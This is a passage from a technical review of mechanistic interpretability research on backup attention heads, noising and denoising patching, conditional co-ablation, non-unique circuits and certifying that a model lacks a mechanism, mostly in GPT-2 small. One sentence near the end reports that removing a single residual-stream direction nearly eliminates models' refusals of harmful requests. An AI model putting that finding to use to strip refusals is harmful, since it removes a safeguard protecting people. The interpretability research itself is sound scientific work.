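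Zhang and colleagues looked for omissions without removing anything from the model, by comparing its mistakes with the circuit's. Under mean ablation, the hand-built IOI circuit chose the same name as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. They then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the mistakes. Restoring 63 combinations of head and position raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

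This is strong evidence that the circuit omits heads that influence the intact model's choices. It would not reveal a silent backup, because a component like B writes nothing whether the model is right or wrong.

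## How can backups be found without testing every subset?

A circuit with n parts has 2^n subsets, so each added part doubles the number of removals needed for a full completeness test. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have more than 10^43 subsets. Researchers therefore look for a few experiments likely to expose a backup. They can remove the known parts and search again, combine the results of damaging a working run and repairing a broken one, or measure which parts become more important after a removal.

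### Searching again after a knockout

When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers and repeated their path-patching search, they found the backups with only one test per head.

After the knockout, some S-inhibition heads also directly raised the logit difference. Wang and colleagues had already assigned these heads a role, so they chose the eight backups from heads outside the existing classes. Their list therefore omits any head that acts as a backup in addition to its known role. The search also measured only each head's direct effect on the logits, so it could not have found a backup for an S-inhibition head, which works by changing where the name movers attend.

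Which backups appear depends on which component is removed. In the toy network, removing A exposes B, while removing E exposes no backup. Removing a component that supplies the signal to both A and B would disable both, so B would not appear as a backup.

Gong and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They ranked heads by how much more important each became after a removal, then checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. The score in the table (AUC) is the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

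| Removed first | AUC |
|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.94 |
| Two name movers | 0.97 |
| One name mover | 0.94 |
| S-inhibition heads | 0.69 |
| Three random heads that do similar damage | 0.43 |
| Induction heads | 0.36 |
| Three name movers and four heads from outside the circuit | 0.74 |

The experimenter needs to start with the right kind of head, but doesn't need to know every name mover. The right starting point may be harder to find in other models. In the models with two core neurons that Ahmad and colleagues studied, later components responded less to weakening either neuron alone than to weakening both.

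### Damaging a clean run and repairing a corrupted one

Another approach copies activations between a clean run, such as an IOI prompt, and a corrupted run, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. It does not require choosing a part to remove first. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one to test whether the clean activation was necessary for the answer. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer.

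Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are asymmetric. They imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the two words together. Noising the head breaks the answer, but denoising the head alone doesn't restore it, because the other word is still corrupted. Denoising the neuron does restore it, because its clean output already reflects both words.

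The neuron acts as an AND gate. Chen and colleagues built a tiny transformer to compare AND gates with OR gates and adders. The table gives the gate's output when the experimenter corrupts or restores one of its two inputs.

| Gate | Clean run | One input corrupted | Corrupted run | One input restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 1 or 1.5 |

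Noising misses the OR gate because the other input is still clean and keeps the gate on. Denoising misses the AND gate because the other input is still corrupted and keeps the gate off. Both detect the adder, since each of its inputs changes the output by itself.

Most automated searches use noising, and they handle OR gates in different ways. ACDC tests connections one after another and permanently removes those that seem not to matter. At an OR gate, it removes whichever input it tests first and keeps the other, which has become essential. Edge Pruning trains a weight for every connection and also keeps only one input, but which one depends on the starting weights. Edge attribution patching scores each connection while all the others are intact, so it finds neither input.

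Chen and colleagues run each search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. A connection that appears only under noising belongs to an AND gate, one that appears only under denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one that appears under both belongs to an adder. The second search takes far less computation than testing combinations of connections.

The labels depend on the two circuits being about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will contain many adder connections that the denoising circuit is too small to include, and the method will mislabel them as AND connections. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections on the IOI task with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. They judged the error acceptable when the sizes were about equal, and used equal sizes from then on.

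### What the combined search found

They tested the method in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, the greater-than task and a grammar task in which "Many girls insulted" should continue with "themselves". On each task, they compared circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing a circuit found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by noising, so it left less of the mechanism intact. The gap was largest for edge attribution patching, as expected, because that method misses both inputs to an OR gate.

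The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair of circuits differed. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, adding denoising reduced the average difference by about 22 connections for ACDC, 5 for edge attribution patching and 90 for Edge Pruning. These reductions don't show how much the circuits still varied.

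The reductions fit the idea that noising picks one input to each OR gate arbitrarily. The reduction for Edge Pruning may also have a simpler cause, because its combined version averages the weights from two separate training runs, and averaging tends to reduce random variation with or without OR gates.

Faithfulness hardly changed for ACDC and Edge Pruning, as the theory predicts, because one input to an OR gate is enough to reproduce the intact model's output. It improved for edge attribution patching, whose noising circuits lacked even that one input. Denoising alone gave less faithful circuits with all three methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that the fuller circuits are better than existing ones when their faithfulness is about the same.

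They also compared the gates that ACDC found on the IOI task with the published circuit. Nearly all the OR gates received inputs from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly combined heads with different functions. For instance, an induction head needed input from both a head that detects the repeated name and one that attends to the previous token. The connections from the three name movers to the output were labelled as adders, which makes sense because all three contribute to "Mary" in the intact model.

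### Redundant parts and silent backups

Heimersheim and Nanda compare backup heads to OR gates and note that backups don't fit well with the usual definition of a circuit or the usual ways of finding one. The toy network shows why comparing backup heads to OR gates can mislead.

An OR gate describes active redundancy, in which both inputs carry the signal in the clean run. Suppose we add a copy of A to the toy network, remove B and E, and cap the output at 1. Corrupting the copy in the clean run doesn't change the output, because A still supplies 1. But when u = 0, restoring the copy's clean value raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds the copy.

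When u = 0, A, B and E all write 0. Restoring B's clean value changes nothing, because B writes 0 in the clean run too. If the experimenter instead restores only the signal that B reads and leaves A at 0, B writes 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and the logit rises from 0 to 0.5. Denoising can therefore detect a backup that is silent in the clean run by restoring the signal it reads, but not by restoring its output.

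ACDC would still miss B because it works backwards from the output. It tests the connection from B to the output early and drops it, since B writes 0 in both runs. After that, nothing that B receives can affect the answer, so ACDC drops B's inputs as well. Edge attribution patching would keep the connection into B but not the one out of it, which would be a reason to look at B more closely.

The backups in GPT-2 small are somewhat active even before ablation, so denoising is more useful there. In patching experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, four of these backups ranked far higher under denoising than under noising.

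### Measuring which heads become more important

Gong and colleagues published conditional co-ablation in July 2026. Like Wang and colleagues' search, it starts by removing a chosen set of heads, S. The difference is that it measures every other head both before and after that removal:

1. Remove head h from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove S, then remove h as well, and measure how much the output changes further.
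3. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second.

As a formula,

score(h) = V(z_S − z_S,h) − V(z − z_h)

Here z is the intact model's logits for the whole vocabulary, and the subscripts show what has been removed. V is the variance of the change in logits across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, then averaged over prompts. A change that adds the same amount to every logit has size zero.

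The toy network has only one logit, so we can use the squared change in place of V. Removing B from the intact network changes nothing, but removing it after A is gone lowers the logit by 0.5, so B's score is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. Removing E from the intact network raises the logit by 0.3, but once A is gone, E outputs nothing and removing it has no effect, so E's score is 0 − 0.09 = −0.09. An irrelevant component would score 0, so the method ranks the backup, B, above it and the eraser, E, below it.

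Subtracting each head's effect in the intact model makes the ranking of backups much more accurate. On the IOI task, with the three name movers as S, conditional co-ablation recovered the eight documented backups with an AUC of 0.941. Using only the effect after the removal gave 0.758, because that ranking also favours heads that were important all along. Removing each head only from the intact model gave 0.603. Gong and colleagues also compared a gradient-based score before and after the removal, which gave 0.938, so the comparison matters more than the measure of importance.

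The method needs about two runs per candidate head over the test prompts, and it avoids testing the name movers in every combination. A head might back up one name mover, or matter only when two or three are missing. Gong and colleagues proved that the change in a head's effect when S is removed is the sum of its interactions with all these combinations, so removing S once measures their total. But the interactions can partly cancel in that sum, and it leaves out combinations that include heads outside S.

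An AUC of 0.941 still leaves many false positives, since only 8 of the 141 candidates are documented backups. Four of the eight ranked in the top eight heads, and six in the top 20. Dividing the two effects instead of subtracting them raised the AUC to 0.984 and put all eight backups in the top 20. Gong and colleagues kept subtraction as the default, partly because division is unstable when a head has almost no effect in the intact model, as a silent backup would.

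### How hard is the IOI test?

Simpler methods that require no ablation do almost as well. Co-activation ranks heads by how closely their output size tracks that of the name movers across prompts, and it reached an AUC of 0.93. Ranking heads by how much they attend from the last position to the correct name reached 0.96, though this requires knowing what name movers do. Head 10.6, one of the documented backups, puts 29% of its attention on that name even in the intact model. Its contribution to the logit difference is only 0.07 there and rises to 0.21 after the knockout.

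The real backups are therefore detectable in the intact model, though a completely silent component might not be. Co-activation also succeeds partly because all eight backups are in the last three layers. When Gong and colleagues considered only heads in those layers, co-activation fell to 0.776, while conditional co-ablation fell only to 0.909.

A simulation covered a harder case, with 100 nearly silent backups and 100 inert components. Conditional co-ablation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, while two scores based on the intact state did no better than chance. With more noise, conditional co-ablation's AUC fell to 0.63. The simulation supports the reasoning behind the method, but it used synthetic output vectors, not a trained transformer.

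The documented backups are also an imperfect benchmark for conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues found them through a similar knockout. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five heads, using only attention, weights and direct contributions in the intact model. Three of the five were documented backups. Conditional co-ablation recovered the five heads with an AUC of 0.983, so its success does not depend on how Wang and colleagues made their list.

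### Freezing the heads that each method selects

A head that becomes more important after a knockout may not compensate for it. To test for compensation, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, which left a logit difference of 2.29, and then held eight heads at their values from the intact run. Any further drop in the logit difference measures how much those eight heads had compensated by responding to the removal.

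| Heads held at their intact values | Further loss | Documented backups among them |
|---|---|---|
| Documented backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 | 8 |
| Top eight by conditional co-ablation | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 4 |
| Top eight by co-activation | 1.97 ± 0.06 | 3 |
| Top eight by effect after the removal only | 0.03 ± 0.08 | 1 |
| Random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 | 0.25 on average |

The documented backups help preserve the answer, but a larger loss doesn't mean a method has found better backups, because freezing also stops erasers from responding. In the toy network, holding E at −0.3 after removing A produces a loss of 0.3, even though E is not a backup. Likewise, a frozen negative name mover would keep suppressing "Mary" at full strength. A set that includes such heads could produce a large loss, which might explain some of the 1.97 loss for co-activation.

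Gong and colleagues therefore also removed each set of eight heads along with the name movers and compared the result with removing the documented backups. For the heads chosen by conditional co-ablation, the logit difference was off by an average of 0.99, not much better than the 1.24 for random heads. The match was clearer across the whole vocabulary, with a KL divergence of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for random heads. When they added the chosen heads to a circuit without backups, its incompleteness score for the three name movers fell from 0.47 to 0.24. The method finds heads that matter after the knockout, but the evidence that they play the same role as the documented backups is mixed.

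### Other models

No other model has a documented set of backups to check against. Gong and colleagues therefore tested eight more models, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B, on repeated sequences of random tokens. They removed each model's four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four along with ten random heads.

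In five of the eight models, it also did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads. But on average, the method did about as well as gradient-based scores computed only from the intact model. The chosen heads are important for repeating sequences, but they may already have been helping with this before the removal. Rushing and Nanda also observed informally that later heads don't seem to replace induction heads, which is another reason not to assume that the chosen heads are backups.

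A more direct test in GPT-2 small covered four kinds of removed heads, with three prompt forms for each. The scores agreed with how much each head helped after the removal in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so a high score is weak evidence that a particular head compensates. The main experiments also covered only attention heads, so they would not have found backups in the MLP layers.

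### Backups for the backups

All three approaches can miss a component that responds only when both a part and its backup are gone. We can add such a component, F, to the toy network:

F = 0.2 × (u − A − 2B)

F writes 0 in the intact network. If A is removed, B rises to 0.5, so F still writes 0.2 × (1 − 0 − 1) = 0. F writes 0.2 only when both A and B are removed.

Searching again after removing A would find B but not F. Conditional co-ablation would give F a score of zero, because removing F changes nothing whether or not A is there. Restoring F's clean value in a run with u = 0 would also change nothing. F also makes B look less important, since removing B after A lowers the logit by 0.3 when F is present, instead of 0.5. Restoring only the signal that F reads would reveal F, as it does for B. But in a real model, the signal may reach a head through many other components, and the experimenter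 would have to know which of them to restore.

GPT-2 small may contain something like F. Removing the three name movers and the eight documented backups together lowered the logit difference by 1.30, leaving about half of the original 2.57. The rest may come from components that were contributing all along, further backups, or both.

The freezing test gives another clue. After the knockout, the direct contribution of the documented backups rose by 1.11 logits, but preventing that rise caused a loss of only 0.57. Something else must have made up the difference, though it could be erasers or the final normalisation rather than another set of backups.

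An experimenter can look for further backups by adding the ones already found to S and repeating the search. With Gong and colleagues' method, each new round needs less computation because the measurements from the intact model can be reused. But a head wrongly added to S can make later searches less accurate. Half of the method's top eight heads were not documented backups, and adding four heads from outside the circuit to the name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74. Each round therefore needs a check on which heads to add.

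## Can these tests show that a network lacks a mechanism?

A search for backups can find nothing even when a backup exists, as with F in the toy network. The same problem arises whenever researchers want to conclude that a model does not do something. Suppose they ask whether a language model plans ahead, for example by choosing a rhyme before it writes the line that leads up to it. They ablate and patch its components, find none that affects the choice of rhyme in advance, and reason as follows:

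1. If the model planned, these tests would have found a part that does the planning.
2. The tests found no such part.
3. So the model does not plan.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on step 1, which needs four further premises. The first is that the tests covered every route by which a plan could affect the output. The second is that the prompts were ones on which the model would plan. The third is that the units tested, such as heads, were the right ones for finding a plan. The fourth is that no other explanation fits the results equally well.

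The premise about other explanations matters because researchers seldom rely only on a failed search for planning. More often, they find a circuit that does the task without planning and conclude that the network doesn't plan. That conclusion is justified only if any circuit that plans would have failed the same tests.

### Different circuits with the same score

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine a single set of values for its parameters. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits in this network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and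 a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for neurons that match it. They tried only two algorithms in the XOR network, and both matched perfectly, each in several places. A researcher who stopped after testing one would have had no reason to suspect the other. The team leaves open whether an explanation has to be unique, since one that only predicts or controls behaviour may not need to be. But it does have to be unique if finding it is the basis for claiming that the network lacks some other mechanism.

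Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2 small. Their search learns which of the model's roughly 32,500 connections to keep and sets the rest to zero. After finding a circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing that circuit's connections. On the IOI task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that both chose the right name every time. Removing either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. But each circuit uses around 70% of the model's components, and most of these are in both.

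The paper also gives a theorem that treats each connection as adding a fixed amount to the logits. If we divide the possible logits into boxes of width δ, and there are more circuits of a given size than boxes, at least two circuits must fall in the same box, so their logits differ by at most δ. With enough circuits in a box, some pair will have few connections in common. If the logits of both circuits are also close enough to the full model's, both will give the same answers as the model.

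The experiments are better evidence than the theorem. The theorem's counting argument shows only that the two circuits agree with each other, and two circuits that fail in the same way would satisfy it equally well. Their closeness to the full model is a separate assumption. The theorem counts one connection per head and MLP layer, or 156 in GPT-2 small, which allows 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. If each prompt multiplies the number of boxes by ten, 47 prompts give more boxes than circuits, and the argument no longer guarantees that any two circuits agree.

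*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested neurons instead of connections. It started from a demonstration in which the company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B and changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". To answer the riddle, the model must first identify the main character as Simba and then say who killed Simba's father. Yavuz chose 12 neurons for each of several such two-step questions, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the first step alone made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

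Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was stronger. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects roughly add up, which suggests that when many neurons push the same way and the model's preference is weak, any few of them can change the answer. Separate subsets therefore need not be separate mechanisms.

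Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the stated conclusions vary with the analyst's choices. This matters because the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would write an incompatible one. Mahale varied seven choices on which published studies differ, including the search method, the type of ablation and the measure of success, giving 15,840 combinations for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers carry out the task and how many components take part.

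Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next most common to the late layers. An analyst who reached the first might have concluded that the late layers contain nothing specific to the task, although the name movers are there.

The 73% figure overstates the disagreement about mechanisms. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statement, the figure fell to 27%. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and circuits that small chose the right name only about half the time. Differences between circuits that fail at the task are weak evidence of how the model succeeds.

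### Many mechanisms or many versions of one?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the opposing interpretation. The researchers tested five Pythia models on copying. After a sequence such as A B C D, the model sees A B C again and should continue with D. They drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and ran the ACDC circuit search three times on each set in each model, which produced 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from different bands shared 37% of their connections on average, and circuits from the same band shared only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search.

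Connections found only with rare words helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as they helped with rare words, depending on the model. If the circuits were specialised, these connections should have helped mainly with rare words. They also achieved nothing by themselves. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the same procedure distinguished the two rules. They conclude that ACDC selects more or less arbitrarily among redundant connections that serve one mechanism.

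Some of the results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* fit this interpretation. Twenty penalised searches on the IOI task found circuits that together used 7,382 connections, only 11 of which appeared in every circuit. Those 11 alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, so circuits that hardly overlap can still depend on the same few connections.

Three of the 11 connections reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of "Mary" in the intact model. In this circuit its queries and keys receive no information, so it probably attends equally to every position. It would then suppress each name in proportion to how often it occurs, and "John" occurs twice. If so, the circuit predicts "Mary" through a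 mechanism that the intact model does not use, and its high accuracy is an artefact of the test.

When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed these three connections from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52%. When they barred the search from using them, it found no circuit that was right more than 80% of the time. But after they split the prompts by the order of the names, the search found working circuits for each half without the three connections, so even this core is not strictly necessary.

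They also argue that their circuits differ from backups because all of them are active when the model runs normally. Their tests can't establish this, because they ran each circuit with everything else set to zero, which is the condition that activates a backup. In the version of the toy network where D supplies the signal to both A and B, the circuit {D, A} alone gives a logit of 1.0 and {D, B} alone gives 0.5, so both favour the right answer. Removing either circuit from the full network removes D, which leaves no signal. Both circuits therefore pass the tests, even though B writes 0 in every ordinary run.

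Mahale argues that the circuits really differ. Versions of one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but pairs of circuits agreed on only 60% of prompts, about as often as chance would predict from their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size. This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable when they run alone. It is weaker evidence about the intact model, which almost never fails at this task. The circuits' failures come from what each analyst removed, and different removals can damage a single mechanism in different ways.

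A model may use a component that is absent from one circuit, whether the circuits are versions of one mechanism or belong to several. If they are versions of one mechanism, a component that never appears in their shared core across repeated searches is probably not essential to it. If the model has several mechanisms, that component may still be essential to one that the searches didn't find.

A stricter search target reduces the ambiguity. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran the search method Edge Pruning twice, first requiring circuits to choose the right name and then requiring them to match the model's whole probability distribution. The least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections under the first requirement and 34% under the second.

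### Prompts that never call on the mechanism

A search can find only what the model does on the prompts researchers supply. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how much this matters in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For four tasks, including IOI, they wrote variants that change the wording, complexity or subject matter but not the task, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant was still faithful on another.

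The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. For IOI alone, the counts were 3, 14 and 4. Some failures were large. One task lists the contents of several boxes and asks about one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

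A failed transfer doesn't prove that the model uses a different mechanism. When transfer works in only one direction, one mechanism may include the other. Even the pairs that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 45%, not far below the 54% for pairs that transferred both ways. But the reason for the failure matters little for a claim of absence, because the search on one variant still missed something the model needs for the other.

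Broader data solve only part of the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic prompts with the box prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the search found one circuit, with a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. The circuits for the separate tasks scored only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's prompts, so the mixed circuit must have combined two mechanisms, but this could not be inferred from its high scores alone. These searches also average each connection's score over all the prompts, so a mechanism that only a few prompts use could fall below the cut-off. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then searching within each group.

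A model might plan when it writes verse but not when it writes a shopping list. A search for planning that tests only shopping lists could at most show that the model doesn't plan when it writes them.

### What a finite experiment can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about a network's workings an experiment can settle at all. Their answer depends on a quantity called the information distance, D*. It measures how well a single trial distinguishes the actual network, on average, from the most similar network for which the claim is false, assuming the best mix of trials. To assert a true claim with a probability of error of at most α, an experimenter needs on average

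number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D*

If α is 5% and D* is 0.01, this comes to about 300 trials. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough.

The toy network shows how D* can be zero. A copy of the network without B gives the same output on every input, so varying the input cannot distinguish the two networks, however many prompts are used. Setting A to 0 does distinguish them, because the logit is then 0.5 with B and 0 without it. The premise that the tests covered every route therefore requires the right kind of experiment, regardless of how much data is collected.

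He and colleagues then tested sets of heads on the IOI task in GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. In each model, they took the 14 heads with the largest individual effects and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The prompts in a pair differ only in which name occurs twice, so they have different correct answers. For each subset, they copied the heads' outputs at the last position from one prompt into the other, and counted a success if the model then preferred the answer to the prompt the outputs came from.

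All six models do the task with about 99% accuracy or better, but GPT-2 small needs three heads for the copying to succeed more than 90% of the time, while the other five need two. In each model, only one subset of the 14 heads worked at that smallest size. This result is much simpler than the thousands of overlapping connections that other searches found. The number of circuits that pass a test evidently depends on how finely researchers divide the network and whether they accept any working circuit or only the smallest.

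He and colleagues also tested each of the 144 heads individually and every pair of them. In GPT-2 small, no single head or pair was enough, which does show an absence, though a narrow one.

Testing all pairs can expose a silent backup. In the toy network, suppose u is 1 and the experimenter copies in values from an input where u is −1. Copying A alone leaves the logit positive, at 0.3, because B compensates. Copying B alone changes nothing, since B writes 0 on both inputs. Copying both gives −0.7, and the answer switches. A test limited to the 14 heads with the largest individual effects would miss B, because B has no individual effect. Testing larger groups takes much more computation, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs but 487,344 triples.

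The number of interventions needed also depends on the form of the claim. Showing that at most three heads are enough takes only one example, while showing that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. Claims of absence have this second form. He and colleagues tested both kinds in seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, drawing new prompts until the evidence was sufficient. They certified 220 of 223 claims of the first kind, with between 32 and 45,000 interventions each, and all 118 claims of the second kind. For the second kind, ruling out all the single heads in a model took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all the pairs took 100,000 to 300,000.

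A common shortcut is to measure every candidate on the same batch of prompts and accept any that pass the threshold. When claims were false by half a percentage point, this shortcut accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and still 16% of the time with 2,000.

These certificates cover only whole heads at the last position. A model that determines its rhyme early may store it at an earlier position, where these experiments made no interventions. Yavuz also changed neurons only at the last position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did not test for specialisation by position or among the features inside a component.

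The right unit to test may be a direction in the residual stream rather than a component such as an attention head. He and colleagues also found that removing a single such direction in each of five models lowered the models' refusal rate on harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. A search through heads would not have tested that direction, so it could have found no single part responsible for refusing.

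### Proofs instead of samples

The certificates from He and colleagues hold for prompts drawn at random from a fixed set, whereas a proof can cover every input in a region. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to obtain such proofs with software for verifying neural networks. The researchers join a copy of the circuit to the full network and give both the same input. The software then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a set amount δ for any input close enough to the chosen examples. A second kind of guarantee keeps the example fixed and lets the omitted components take any values they could reach on inputs in the region. In experiments on vision models that are standard in verification research, circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the full models after tiny changes to the input.

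Neither guarantee shows that a circuit is the only one. The paper illustrates this with a network that combines the values of six nodes by XOR, so the output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1. The whole network returns its second input, x₂. One node alone gives the same result, and so do two others combined, which hold x₁ and (x₁ XOR x₂). These two circuits have no node in common, but both match the network on every possible input and contain nothing unnecessary.

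In the toy network, the second guarantee would certify {A, E}, because B can only be 0 on an ordinary input. The certificate would be correct about what the network uses, but inferring that the network has no other way to produce the answer would be wrong. A claim that a model "lacks" a mechanism can mean that the model doesn't use the mechanism or that it doesn't have it at all.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a program takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, and a shorter proof seems to require more understanding of the model. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing the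 proof on small transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers, with 151 random seeds.

A worst-case proof of a network's accuracy must account for every component, including those nobody thought to test. If the explanation doesn't cover what a component does, the proof must assume the most harmful effect it could have, which lowers the bound on accuracy. A tight bound therefore rules out unexplained components that often make the answer wrong. It doesn't rule out components that produce the same answer in a second way, since these don't reduce accuracy.

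Gross and colleagues identify "compounding structureless errors" as the main obstacle. These are small deviations from the explanation that follow no pattern, so the proof must allow for the worst case at each step, and the allowances accumulate. Their proofs cover one simple task in small transformers. The certificates from He and colleagues extend to models with 7.6 billion parameters, but they have a 5% risk of error and don't cover prompts of a different kind.
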